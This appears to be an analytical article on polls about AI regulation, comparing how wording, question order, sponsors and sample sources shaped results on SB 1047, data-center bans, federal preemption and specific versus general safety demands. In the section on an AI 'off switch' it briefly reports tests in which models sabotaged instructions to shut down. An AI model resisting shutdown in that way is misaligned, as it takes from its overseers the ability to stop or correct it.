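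The 19-point range isn't the effect of wording. In its method note, the institute attributes the range to split-sample experiments, but the detailed tables from the AI Policy Institute (2026) show about 1,007 answers to each question, so the same people answered all eight. AIPI could have randomized only the order of the questions or of the options. The questions cover eight different proposals, and a voter can support one and reject another without being influenced by wording.

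Among the five forced choices, support for oversight falls as the alternative includes more safety measures. It is 78% when the alternative is no regulation, 69% when it is a focus on AI opportunity with no new review requirements, 68% when it is light-touch oversight, 65% when it is voluntary review and 62% when it is company-led standards. The question format doesn't seem to matter much, since support averages 68% across the five forced choices and 65% across the three support/oppose questions.

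The order of the questions may matter more. In the classic 1948 experiment, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley reported that 36% of Americans would let Communist reporters work in the United States when asked that question first, but 73% would when first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters. People who had just claimed a right for their own side found it hard to refuse it to the other. Schuman and Presser found a gap of about 20 points when they repeated the test in 1980.

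In AIPI's survey, the first of the eight questions drew the least support and the last two drew the most. Support averaged about 65% across the first six and about 75% across the last two. Between those two groups, AIPI asked people whether there is a serious risk of losing control of AI, whether companies should hold off on AI smarter than humans, and whether the strongest systems need an off switch. More than 80% agreed with each. People who had just agreed with all three would probably find it awkward to oppose a bill for safety tests a few minutes later. AIPI says in its method note that it used "neutral ordering", and the last two proposals may simply be more popular. Asking half the sample about the bill first would show whether the order mattered.

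AIPI acknowledges in its web summary of the survey that "the size of the oversight majority depends on the question." The direction of opinion looks more secure, because even on the weakest of the eight questions, more than twice as many people favored oversight as opposed it. Only a very large wording effect, like Payne's or Hyman and Sheatsley's, could reverse that.

### One data-center ban at 57% and at 38%

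AIPI's cleanest comparison is between two questions about data centers. Both offered, in identical words, the option not to allow new ones in the respondent's community. When the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific regulation, 57% chose not to allow them, 21% chose the alternative and 22% weren't sure. When the alternative was data centers whose AI systems have to follow guardrails, 38% chose not to allow them and 47% chose the alternative.

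Since the same people answered both questions, at least 19% of voters must have stopped backing the ban when the alternative improved. Sampling error would not explain why support fell by similar amounts across groups: 19 points among Democrats, 20 among Republicans, 18 among independents, and 22 among both the youngest and the oldest voters.

Besides the alternative, the order of the options also changed, with the ban listed second in the first question and first in the other. In written surveys, people tend to favor options near the top of a list, so the new position should have helped the ban, if it did anything. The true effect of the guardrails may therefore be a little larger than 19 points.

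It is less clear why the guardrails changed voters' answers. AIPI's description includes safety requirements, security standards, transparency rules, protection against extreme risks, and job protections such as retraining. None of these affects a data center's noise, water use or electricity bill, which are the usual local complaints. The voters who switched may have cared about AI all along, or they may have been drawn to an option that listed five benefits. The unregulated option also included an unattractive provision that made users of AI bear all the responsibility for illegal activity.

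AIPI concludes that voters most clearly oppose data centers without rules. The 73% to 6% result between the two kinds of data center supports that. But questions that don't mention AI rules get nearly the same answers as AIPI's unregulated version. YouGov found 60% opposed to a data center in their community and 24% in favor, and Annenberg found 61% opposed. Apparently people picture the kind of data center they could get today. A company that promised guardrails might win some of them over, but they would have to believe the promise, which survey respondents don't have to consider.

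Annenberg's poll offered a middle option, "neither", which a quarter of people chose. Only 14% supported new data centers, ten points fewer than in YouGov's poll, while opposition was the same in both. If wording explains the difference, about two in five of the people who chose "neither" would otherwise have been lukewarm supporters, and most of the rest would have been unsure, as 16% were in YouGov's poll.

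### Careless and false answers

Wording matters only if people read the question, and some don't. In opt-in panels, a few will click anything to collect the reward. In a 2020 study of online polls, Pew estimated that 4% to 7% of respondents in opt-in samples were bogus, compared with 1% in panels recruited by mail. Bogus respondents tended to give positive answers whatever the question was, and 84% of them passed a standard attention check, the kind of safeguard AIPI uses. In 2024 Pew reported that 12% of adults under 30 in one opt-in survey had claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. These errors are concentrated among respondents who say, truthfully or not, that they are young or Hispanic.

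That matters for AI polls because probability samples and opt-in samples give opposite pictures of the young:

| Poll, 2026 | Recruitment | Against a local data center: youngest | Older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, June–July | probability panel | 70% (ages 18–29) | 57% (65 and over) |
| Economist/YouGov, May 29–June 1 | opt-in panel | 50% (under 30) | 62% (30 and over) |
| AIPI, June, unregulated version | opt-in panels | 49% (ages 18–34) | 65% (65 and over) |

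Young adults are the age group most opposed to data centers in Annenberg's randomly recruited sample, but the least opposed in both opt-in samples. AP-NORC, which also recruits at random, found people under 30 more worried about the speed of AI than people over 60. In AIPI's poll, 32% of voters under 35 opposed the bill for safety tests, compared with 4% of those 65 and over.

Only 8% of Annenberg's youngest group supported a local data center, compared with 32% of YouGov's. Heavy AI use among young volunteers probably isn't the main reason for the gap, because heavy users in Annenberg's data were almost as opposed to data centers as people who don't use AI (60% compared with 64%). Careless answers can't explain the whole gap either. About a quarter of YouGov's young respondents would have had to click "support" without reading, or somewhat fewer if some real supporters in Annenberg's survey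 chose "neither". The two surveys probably also reached different kinds of young people.

Careless answers usually change a poll's overall result only modestly. If 5% of a sample chose at random among "support", "oppose" and "not sure", true support of 73% would show up as 71%. Respondents who say yes to everything would raise the figure instead. But opt-in results for young people are hard to trust, and AIPI relies on those respondents for its claim that age is the widest divide in its study, with concern at 41% among voters under 35 and 73% among those 65 and over.

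## Why do polls on the same proposal give opposite results?

Sponsors with opposite goals sometimes poll the same proposal within days of each other. In early August 2024, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) found that 65% of California voters supported a state bill on AI safety and 25% opposed it. Less than a week later, a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, found 28% in support and 46% opposed.

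The bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September, would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training an AI model to test it for catastrophic risks and follow a safety plan. According to The American Prospect, the state attorney general could have sued a developer that ignored its plan or fell short of industry best practice if its model caused harm or imminently threatened public safety.

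A legislative committee heavily amended the bill on August 15, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. Both pollsters had finished by then, so a change in the bill can't explain the gap.

| Sponsor and date (2024) | Who answered | Support | Oppose | Neither | Support among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July 9 | 1,000 Californians | 59% | 20% | 22% not sure | 75% |
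| AIPI, August 4–5 | 1,000 California voters | 65% | 25% | about 10% | 72% |
| California Chamber of Commerce, August 9–12 | 1,005 likely California voters | 28% | 46% | 26% neutral | 38% |
| AIPI with Dean Ball, September 13–14 | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% | 25% | about 13% | 71% |
| Economic Security Project Action, September 11–13 | 1,136 voters nationwide | 80% | not given | not given | not given |

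*The last column is arithmetic, as are the "neither" shares for AIPI's August and September polls.*

### The same bill in three descriptions

Three of these questions are worth reading phrase by phrase. They come from the AI Policy Institute's (AIPI) *SB 1047 Survey* (2024); *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024), by the Chamber's pollster Rosenblatt; and AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, which reports a question that AIPI wrote with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill.

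| | AIPI, July | Chamber, August | AIPI with Ball, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bill does | makes companies run safety tests; makes developers liable for catastrophic harm if they "did not take appropriate precautions" | creates a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed"; could fine small startups tens of millions of dollars | requires safety protocols, audits and certified compliance; creates a state board; lets the attorney general sue |
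| Case for | AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, so California must check that developers are careful | none | the same |
| Case against | hurts innovation, adds red tape, drives companies away, hits small and open-source developers hardest; supporters are "fear mongering" | companies would leave and take jobs and investment with them | concentrates power in the industry by harming open-source AI, which competition and safety research need |
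| Order | for, then against | against only | against, then for |
| Answer without a side | "not sure" | "neutral" | about 13% took no side |

The Chamber's description leaves out safety tests and the disasters they were meant to prevent. Someone who knew only this description would think the bill was a scheme for controlling startups and fining those that disobey "state bureaucrats". Perhaps surprisingly, 28% still supported it.

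The reference to "small startup companies" is the least accurate part. The bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which The American Prospect reported was more than the estimated cost of any known model. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the range of developers covered among the points that opponents got wrong. But AIPI didn't mention the threshold either, and in July it gave respondents a milder version of the same claim as one of the opponents' arguments.

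When the Chamber polled, the bill would have created a new agency, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee compliance, although the poll's phrase "determine how AI models can be developed" suggests much wider powers. Just before the final votes in late August, the Chamber publicized the opposition it had found, but by then amendments had removed the proposed regulator, according to Fortune (2024). A smaller board remained, mainly to write auditing standards, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*.

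The Chamber's description opened with the agency, the least popular part of the bill, and left out the popular parts. When AIPI asked about eight parts of the bill one at a time in July, the agency, called the Frontier Model Division, had the least support, with 53% in favor, 13% against and 34% unsure. Safety measures got 74%, and liability for catastrophic harm got 70%. AIPI's July description included tests and liability but left out the agency.

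The preceding question may also have lowered support. Just before asking about SB 1047, Rosenblatt told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. The state had roughly 18 million payroll jobs. He then asked how important it was for California to lead the industry, and 80% answered very or somewhat important.

### Which differences mattered

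Comparing the three questions rules out some explanations. The warning that companies would leave can't explain most of the gap, because AIPI's July question included it too and got 59% support. Mentioning a new regulator and the threat of state penalties can't either, because the question AIPI wrote with Ball mentioned a board and lawsuits and got 62% support. Offering a "neutral" option probably made little difference, since about the same share chose "not sure" in July.

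That leaves the features that only the Chamber's question had. The Chamber gave no reason to support the bill, mentioned fines on small startups, used words such as "burdensome" and "bureaucrats", and put the jobs forecast just before the question. Nobody ran a split-ballot experiment, so it's impossible to say how much each contributed. Leaving out the case for the bill probably mattered most, because respondents heard about its costs but not its benefits.

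Differences of about ten points need less explaining, because AIPI's own figures rose from 59% in July to 65% in early August and 70% in late August. The late August question, as quoted in The American Prospect, opens with the same description as July's. In early August, opposition rose almost as much as support, and the undecided share fell by half. Support for the separate provisions also rose by about ten points, according to AI Policy Institute's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic's Proposed Changes*. These changes look more like the result of a sample with fewer undecided people than of growing public support for the bill. But that kind of variation would not produce the 37-point gap between AIPI's August poll and the Chamber's.

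### Complaints about both sides

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, called the Chamber's wording the most "manipulative push poll question" he had ever seen and said it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". A Democratic strategist with no link to the bill told The American Prospect that the question was "really badly biased". Teri Olle, whose organization co-sponsored the bill, pointed out that even this question hadn't produced a majority against the bill.

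Strictly speaking, a push poll is a campaign message disguised as a survey, which callers deliver to as many voters as they can without caring about the answers. The Chamber interviewed about a thousand people and wanted the results, so the term doesn't fit its poll. The Chamber's spokeswoman, Denise Davis, replied that the question came directly from language in the bill and highlighted the penalties developers could face. Her reply may justify the question's mention of fines, but not its mention of small startups.

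The Chamber also handled the poll's release poorly. It got the result into Politico's California newsletter before publishing the full results, which it quietly added later that day. Rosenblatt addressed his memo to "Interested Parties" and didn't name the client who paid for it.

AIPI also had critics, and it acknowledged in its September release that people had objected to earlier polls showing wide support for the bill. Its July wording has faults. "Fear mongering" attacks the other side's motives, which few undecided people would find persuasive, and "appropriate precautions" makes the liability rule hard to object to. AIPI also has a stake in the result, since its stated mission is to convey how Americans feel about AI and use that to "pressure lawmakers to take action". The strategist who disliked the Chamber's question thought AIPI's was much fairer, though its choice of points was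 debatable.

### What the joint question settles

Ball was a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center and skeptical of AI regulation. He developed the September questions with AIPI's director, Daniel Colson. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, written by a supporter of the bill, calls this an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a test together so that neither side can easily dismiss the result.

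Voters backed the bill by 62% to 25%, and 53% of Republicans supported it. Among people who took a side, 71% were in favor, compared with 75% and 72% in AIPI's two earlier polls. So AIPI's flawed wording hadn't inflated support by much, while the Chamber's had lowered it a lot.

Ball's involvement made more difference later in the survey. In July and early August, AIPI asked whose arguments people agreed with more, and only 16% sided with its version of the opponents' case. In the joint poll, the opponents argued that the bill could concentrate power, that lawmakers should deal with current harms, and that long-term risks are a matter for the national government. This time 28% sided with the opponents and 54% with the supporters. AIPI had earlier given opponents weaker arguments than a real opponent would choose.

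The lead shrank again, with 48% in favor and 33% against, when AIPI listed who was on each side. Supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the Los Angeles Times, and opponents included Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco's mayor and many startups. Within this one survey, the supporters' lead fell from 37 points, the result AIPI put in its headline, to 26 and then 15 as people heard more from both sides.

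Much of the support was also tentative. In AIPI's July poll, 59% of respondents supported the bill, but only 47% thought their representatives should vote for it, with 15% against and 38% not sure. The joint question shows that most Californians liked a summary of SB 1047 that one of its critics had approved, but not whether they would have kept that view through a long campaign.

### Polls from the bill's own sponsors

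The organizations behind SB 1047 reported higher support than AIPI did. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor, commissioned a statewide poll in May 2024 that found 77% support. In September, Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reported that 80% of registered voters nationwide wanted Newsom to sign the bill.

Most of those voters didn't live in California and had probably never heard of the bill, so their answers must have depended heavily on how YouGov described it. Economic Security Project Action didn't include the question in its release. It says the 80% is consistent with the 77% and with a 75% from a poll of the state's Latino voters, but the three polls covered different populations. When AIPI asked Californians in July whether Newsom should sign the bill, 52% said he should, 14% wanted a veto and 34%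 weren't sure.

### One national standard, or a ban on state laws

Polls on preemption disagree just as sharply, mainly because one side asks about ending state AI laws and the other asks about the single federal rule that supporters usually want instead.

Business groups ask about a single national rule. TechNet, a network of technology executives, had Morning Consult ask registered voters in June and November 2025 whether they would prefer "a single national development policy around artificial intelligence" or "50 individual states mandating their own development policies", "even if neither is exactly right". Both times 71% chose the national policy and 29% the states, according to TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025) and November topline. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants more safeguards, also used Morning Consult for its 2026 poll of Republicans, so the polling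 firm's name doesn't indicate which way a question leans.

Opponents of preemption ask voters about the ban on state regulation. Days before TechNet's June poll, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media released a survey of 1,022 voters on a budget bill provision that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 59% opposed it. The Senate later rejected the provision 99 to 1. In November, when Congress was considering the idea again, YouGov asked voters about a provision in a military spending bill that would "block states from regulating artificial intelligence". The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1* reports that 57% were against it and 19% in favor.

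| Sponsor and date | What respondents chose between | Result | No view |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet, June and November 2025 | one national policy, or 50 states "mandating their own" | 71% national, 29% states | not offered |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | supporting or opposing a provision to "block states" | 19% support, 57% oppose | 24% |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | the federal government or the states taking the lead | 52% federal, 15% states | 33% |
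| AIPI, June 2026 | barring states, letting them act until Congress does, or letting them act indefinitely | 16%, 50% and 20% | 14% |

TechNet's question doesn't mention that preemption would override state laws, though the word "single" implies it. It also doesn't mention that Congress might pass no rules of its own. The state option describes "50" states "mandating" things, which makes state regulation sound chaotic. Respondents also couldn't choose both federal and state rules, which 73% of people in Common Sense Media's poll wanted.

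After the first choice, TechNet gave its November respondents several statements about the need for a national standard. For example, it asked whether "fragmented" state rules would weaken the response to national security threats. It gave only one sentence to the case for state laws, which was that federal regulation is too slow and states should lead. TechNet then repeated the original question "after learning more", and support for the national policy rose from 71% to 75%. In June it had risen from 71% to 76%. These gains are small given how one-sided the statements were. But the first answers weren't entirely unprompted, because respondents had already answered questions about China winning the AI race and rated a statement in favor of a national standard.

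TechNet also split its November sample to test two wordings of a statement. Half the respondents read that "individual states" should not control AI development for the rest of the country, and the other half read "large states like California or Texas". About 17% disagreed with the general version and 23% with the one that named states, possibly because people who live in those states or like their politics didn't want them overruled.

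Both sides overstate their results. TechNet's press release *Large Bipartisan Majority of Americans Want a Single National AI Development Policy* (2025) reports that 68% think state and local authorities "should not set security standards when it comes to AI". But respondents had agreed with a statement about *national* security standards, which hardly anyone would want a local government to set. The Institute for Family Studies claims that majorities across the parties reject preemption, but by its own figures, 43% of Trump voters oppose it, 25% favor it and 32% are unsure.

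### Why both camps can be right

The Annenberg Public Policy Center, which has no stake in the dispute, asked in February and March 2026 whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI. Respondents preferred the federal government by 52% to 15%, and a third weren't sure. Among those who took a side, 78% chose the federal government, slightly more than in TechNet's polls. This makes TechNet's number believable on the question of who should lead.

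Most people apparently prefer national rules but don't want to give up state rules before the national ones exist. When the AI Policy Institute gave voters three options in June 2026, half chose to let states regulate until Congress passes federal legislation. Only 16% of voters, and 20% of Republicans, would bar the states outright. That is close to the 19% of respondents who supported blocking them in the Institute for Family Studies poll.

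The middle option in AIPI's question can be counted for either side. AIPI adds the 50% who chose it to the 20% who would let states act indefinitely, and reports that 70% want states to keep some authority. A business group could just as correctly add that 50% to the 16% and report that 66% want states to give way to Congress sooner or later.

The polls on SB 1047 had already shown the same pattern. Rosenblatt asked Californians which level of government was best placed to make AI policy, and they preferred the federal level by 51% to 25%. A month later, AIPI and Ball asked whether California should lead if Congress remained inactive or leave the subject to the federal government. This time 47% wanted California to lead, and 34% preferred to leave it to the federal government. The mention of an inactive Congress probably explains much of the difference.

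In 2026, each side has continued to stress either what voters would gain or what they would lose. When the White House published a national AI framework in March, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Lauds Unified National Framework Governing AI* (2026) welcomed it as a way "to prevent a 50-state patchwork". In June, the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, polled the home districts of Representatives Obernolte and Trahan about their bill. The bill would set up federal oversight through private verifiers and block state laws on developing AI models. The Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) presents the result as opposition to weakening protection against catastrophic risks. A fair question would describe what voters would gain and lose, then ask whether they support the whole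 proposal.

### A test for sponsored polls

Sponsors can get opposite headlines by asking different questions. In July 2026, Idaho Business Review's *Americans hold favorable views on AI benefits despite concerns* (2026) reported that 56% of voters had a favorable view of AI's benefits. The poll's sponsor was Build American AI, an offshoot of a political committee funded mostly by technology industry figures, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A month earlier, AIPI had found that 56% of voters were more concerned than excited about AI. Many people could truthfully give both answers, since one question is about AI's benefits and the other is about whether concern outweighs excitement.

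A reader who comes across a poll like these can check it in a few minutes:

1. Find the exact question. If the sponsor hasn't published it, the percentage can't support much.
2. Compare the description with the bill. Look for who the bill covers, what it makes them do and what happens if they don't.
3. Ask whether a supporter and an opponent would each accept the argument given for their side. If one side has no argument, the poll shows how well the other side's message works.
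4. Look for the answer that a hesitant person would want, such as "not sure", "both" or a milder measure.
5. Read the questions that came just before. A forecast of millions of jobs or a warning about bioweapons can carry over into the next answer.
6. Check that the headline matches the wording and that the sample matches the people who get to decide.

Readers can still learn from a flawed poll by looking for results its sponsor wouldn't have wanted, which are more believable than the ones in the press release. In the Chamber's poll, fewer than half of voters opposed SB 1047, even though the question gave no argument for the bill. AIPI found only 53% support for the regulator that the bill would have created.

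## Do specific demands win more support than general warnings about risk?

Many campaigners believe that concrete requests win more support than alarm does. That belief combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a specific measure polls better than a general call for regulation. The second is that hearing about a familiar harm, such as losing a job to AI, increases support for rules more than hearing about a catastrophe does.

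More people support specific AI measures than say they are worried about AI. But specific measures don't reliably win more support than general calls for rules, and when pollsters keep the question format the same, the more detailed proposals do slightly worse. Researchers have found that warnings about jobs and children motivate people more than warnings about extinction, but they have published little on whether either kind changes support for a policy.

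### Support without worry

In July 2026, a team led by Rutgers University in New Jersey surveyed 5,154 adults from online panels, using quotas to match the population on age, gender, race and region. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, half of them described themselves as worried about AI. More people, 59%, wanted AI strictly regulated. Support was highest for three narrow rules on disclosure:

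- 76% said that employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or job applicants;
- 76% said that companies should disclose when AI makes decisions about customers;
- 77% said that schools should disclose when AI evaluates students.

Fewer than 6% disagreed with any of the three. Half the sample was worried about AI and 76% supported disclosure by employers, so at least 26% of adults supported it without being worried.

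Young voters in the AI Policy Institute's June poll are an even clearer case. Only 41% of those under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, but 77% agreed that Congress should make sure someone addresses the risk of losing control of it. So at least 36% wanted Congress to act even though they weren't more concerned than excited. A poll about the public mood can therefore underestimate support for precautions.

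### Two surveys that point in opposite directions

In the Rutgers survey, disclosure polled at least 17 points higher than strict regulation, which seems to show that specific demands win more support than general ones. Undecided people don't explain the gap, since about 93% of those who took a side supported disclosure and 70% supported strict regulation.

AIPI's poll suggests that specific demands win less support than broad ones. A broad package of guardrails got 78% support when the alternative was no regulation, while the three specific proposals for testing or reviewing models before release got between 59% and 71%.

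| Survey, 2026 | What people were asked to support | How specific | Drawback mentioned | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rutgers | Employers disclose when AI evaluates people | names who and what | no | 76% | under 6% |
| Rutgers | Strict rather than minimal regulation | general | yes, less innovation | 59% | 25% |
| AIPI | Guardrails rather than no regulation | mostly general | no | 78% | 8% |
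| AIPI | Company safety tests before release | names who and what | yes | 71% | 13% |
| AIPI | Tests by government experts | names who and what | yes | 59% | 23% |
| AIPI | A guaranteed "off switch" | names nobody | no | 86% | 6% |
| AIPI | Congress addresses the risk of losing control | names who, not what | no | 84% | 7% |
| AIPI | No AI smarter than humans until companies show control | names who and what | no | 82% | 8% |
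| AP-NORC | Keeping AI under human control, as a government priority | general | no | about 80% | not given |

*The Rutgers rows follow its announcement, which summarizes the questions. The AP-NORC figure is the share who called the goal extremely or very important.*

Every question in the table that mentioned a drawback got 71% support or less, and every question that didn't got 76% or more, regardless of how detailed it was. The Rutgers survey mentioned a drawback in its general question, which asked respondents to weigh regulation against innovation, while AIPI's poll did so in its specific questions, each of which included an argument from opponents. The two surveys may disagree only because their sponsors attached the objections to different kinds of question.

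This pattern has exceptions outside the table. AIPI asked people to choose between required and voluntary review without mentioning a drawback, yet only 65% chose required review, probably because voluntary review already sounded acceptable. Quinnipiac's question on independent standards mentioned slower development, and 86% still favored the standards, but most respondents wanted slower development anyway.

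Support also depends on how much a specific rule would change. Disclosure lets an employer keep using AI as long as it tells people. When Rutgers asked about hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for medical procedures, 45% to 54% said AI shouldn't be used at all in those decisions. That position is as specific as disclosure but much stricter, and it got 22 to 31 points less support than disclosure did. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make such decisions without human supervision, so many of the rest wanted AI to have a limited role. For example, 34% would let it assist with hiring but not make the final decision.

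### What an "off switch" would be

AIPI's most popular proposal is a poor example of a specific demand. Its wording doesn't identify who must act, so an outsider couldn't tell whether anyone had met it.

The AI Policy Institute acknowledges in its report that the question didn't specify a mechanism, and it describes three places where researchers would put one:

- **In the hardware.** The government or chip makers could control access to the specialized computers that run the strongest models, for instance through licenses.
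- **In the service.** A company could cut off customers' access to a model, or disable some of its abilities without shutting it down completely.
- **In the building.** Somebody could disconnect the power or the network at the data center.

These measures would affect different people. Licensing chips would impose rules on everyone who buys them, including buyers who never build a dangerous model. A company that runs a model only on its own computers can already cut off access, so a law requiring this might change little. A "guaranteed" shutdown is harder, because a switch at one company doesn't stop a stolen copy. AIPI also cites tests in which models sabotaged instructions to shut down. The 86% probably includes people who pictured a red button and others who pictured chip licensing.

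AIPI's three control statements allow a more direct comparison than the others because they appeared in the same survey, in the same agree/disagree format, and without an opposing argument. Support was 86% for the off switch, 84% for action by Congress and 82% for making companies wait until they can demonstrate control. The last statement is the most specific, because it names who must do what, and it had the least support. But support fell by only two points from each statement to the next, so chance could have produced the order.

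In an older survey, demands that named a target also got slightly less support than looser ones. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* uses responses from 1,099 American adults, who rated their agreement with statements on a seven-point scale between May and July 2023. Support averaged 4.88 for public campaigns to slow AI down and 4.90 for government regulation that slows it, compared with 4.64 for a global ban on data centers large enough to train AI smarter than humans and 4.66 for a ban on developing AI smarter than humans.

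Neither comparison isolates the effect of specificity, because the more specific demands were also stronger. A ban is a bigger step than a slowdown. But neither survey gives any sign that naming a concrete measure raises support when the format stays the same.

The same 2023 data also show some acquiescence, a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. The average rating was 4.90 for "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and 3.40 for the version beginning "I oppose." If everyone had answered consistently, the second average would have been 3.10 (8 − 4.90), so some people must have leaned toward agreeing with both.

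Acquiescence can't account for all of the enthusiasm for human control, though. From September 24 to 28, AP-NORC used a different question format with 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel, asking how important several goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. Fortune reports that about half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. People evidently didn't rate every goal highly just because it was listed.

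The AP-NORC question asked about goals, however, and supporters of almost any AI policy could claim that it keeps AI under human control. Labow reports that Democrats and Republicans rated this goal similarly. In the same poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, so people can agree on the goal without trusting either party to pursue it.

### Conservatives and the word "regulation"

Specific demands are likely to do better among conservatives. In the 1960s, the pollsters Lloyd Free and Hadley Cantril found that many Americans who disliked big government in principle supported particular federal programs. If the same is true of AI policy, conservatives would object more to "more regulation" than to a rule that companies must report dangerous incidents.

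The best evidence on this question comes from focus groups in July and August 2026, in which participants turned a dial to show their reactions to messages about AI. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that conservatives were "grudgingly willing" to accept government regulation after hearing about AI's problems, but were more receptive to specific measures because they distrusted bureaucracy. These measures included risk tests by the Department of Energy, reports of worrying incidents, a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, and stronger export controls on chips. Liberals also liked the measures, but some feared that companies would ignore them or that the government would enforce them badly.

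Focus groups can show why people react as they do, but not how common each reaction is. Engagious doesn't give the number of participants or any scores for the measures. Its groups also heard a long argument for safety rules before discussing them, so their reactions may reflect the argument as much as the measures.

The national surveys offer less support for the theory. In the Rutgers survey, 57% of Republicans wanted AI strictly regulated, compared with 62% of Democrats. The question used the word "regulated", offered minimal regulation as an alternative and mentioned innovation, which should have put anyone who dislikes government in principle off choosing strict regulation. The share of Republicans who were confident in AI to act in the public interest had also risen, from 45% in late 2024 to 56%, while among Democrats it fell from 56% to 44%. At least 13% of Republicans must therefore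 have had that confidence and still wanted strict rules (56 + 57 − 100 = 13).

AIPI found that 77% of Republicans favored guardrails over no regulation, a higher share than supported any of its testing proposals. The word "regulation" may put conservatives off, but not enough to prevent a majority of Republicans from supporting general rules. It might still affect how strongly people support a measure, or what voters would accept from a politician of the other party, which these polls didn't measure.

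### How to test detail on its own

A pollster could separate the effect of detail from the effect of format with a split-ballot experiment that varies both. Each respondent would see one of four versions, picked at random:

| | Agree or disagree, no drawback | Choice against an alternative with a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **General** | "The government should strictly regulate the most powerful AI systems." | The same sentence, or "The government should regulate AI lightly, so that companies can develop it faster." |
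| **Specific** | "Companies should have to let independent auditors examine their most powerful AI systems before release." | The same sentence, or "Companies should decide for themselves whether to use auditors, so that they can develop AI faster." |

*The wordings are illustrations.*

A campaigner could compare the rows to isolate the effect of detail and the columns to isolate the effect of format. If the general version won more support than the specific one in both columns, for example, the campaigner could conclude that adding the auditors had reduced support.

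An experiment comparing specific demands with general warnings should test several measures, because a result based only on auditing might just reflect whether people like auditors. It could assign each respondent a measure at random from a list, such as auditing, incident reports and published test results. The researchers would also need to ask how strict people think each proposal is, so they could tell whether people disliked the detail or the burden it implied.

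The sample would have to be larger than most AI polls use. If support is around 70%, researchers would need about 2,600 people picked at random, or roughly 650 for each version, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect of detail. With weighting like AIPI's, they would need about 4,900. To find out whether detail matters five points more in one format than in the other, they would need four times as many.

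### Purpose matters more than who makes the rules

The conjoint experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* had a sample large enough for that kind of comparison. It covered 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 Americans. Each person compared nine pairs of hypothetical regulations, with three pairs each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each topic began with a short account of AI's benefits and risks, which gave respondents some idea of what they might lose by choosing safety.

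The regulation's aim mattered most. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal when it aimed to protect people from AI harms than when it aimed to strengthen innovation. That figure understates the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs, so the aim couldn't affect those choices. When the aims differed, people must have chosen the proposal to protect people about 60% of the time.

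Who would write the rules and whether they would be national or international each changed people's choices only about a quarter as much. Americans showed the same strong preference for safety, preferred that governments rather than firms write the rules, and had no clear preference between national and international rules.

This suggests that a proposal's aim affects its popularity more than its institutional details do. It doesn't show whether specific demands win more support, though, because every proposal was equally brief and none required a company to do anything in particular, such as testing a model or telling customers about AI. Respondents rated even the less popular options above the midpoint of the scale, so they seem to have liked most kinds of regulation when the proposals didn't describe the burden in detail.

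### Warnings about extinction

A poll question measures support for a demand at one moment. To learn which warnings would increase that support, campaigners need an experiment that assigns messages at random. Critics of extinction warnings worry that talk of a distant catastrophe distracts people from the harms AI does now.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk make people worry less about AI's present harms. Between February and June 2024, they ran three experiments with 10,800 participants from the online panel Prolific, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five news headlines, each with an opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits.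 A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, but only slightly. In two of the experiments, the ratings rose by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. In the last experiment, they rose by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, and this increase was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

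Extinction headlines had inconsistent effects on concern about present harms. They slightly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause these harms in the first experiment, but not reliably in the last one. In the second experiment, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This drop just missed statistical significance after adjustment, and the last experiment didn't reproduce it. Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence that the headlines distracted people from present harms.

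In every group, including the control group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. Most people therefore already believe campaigners who warn about jobs or bias. That may make the message easier to accept, but it leaves less room to change anyone's mind.

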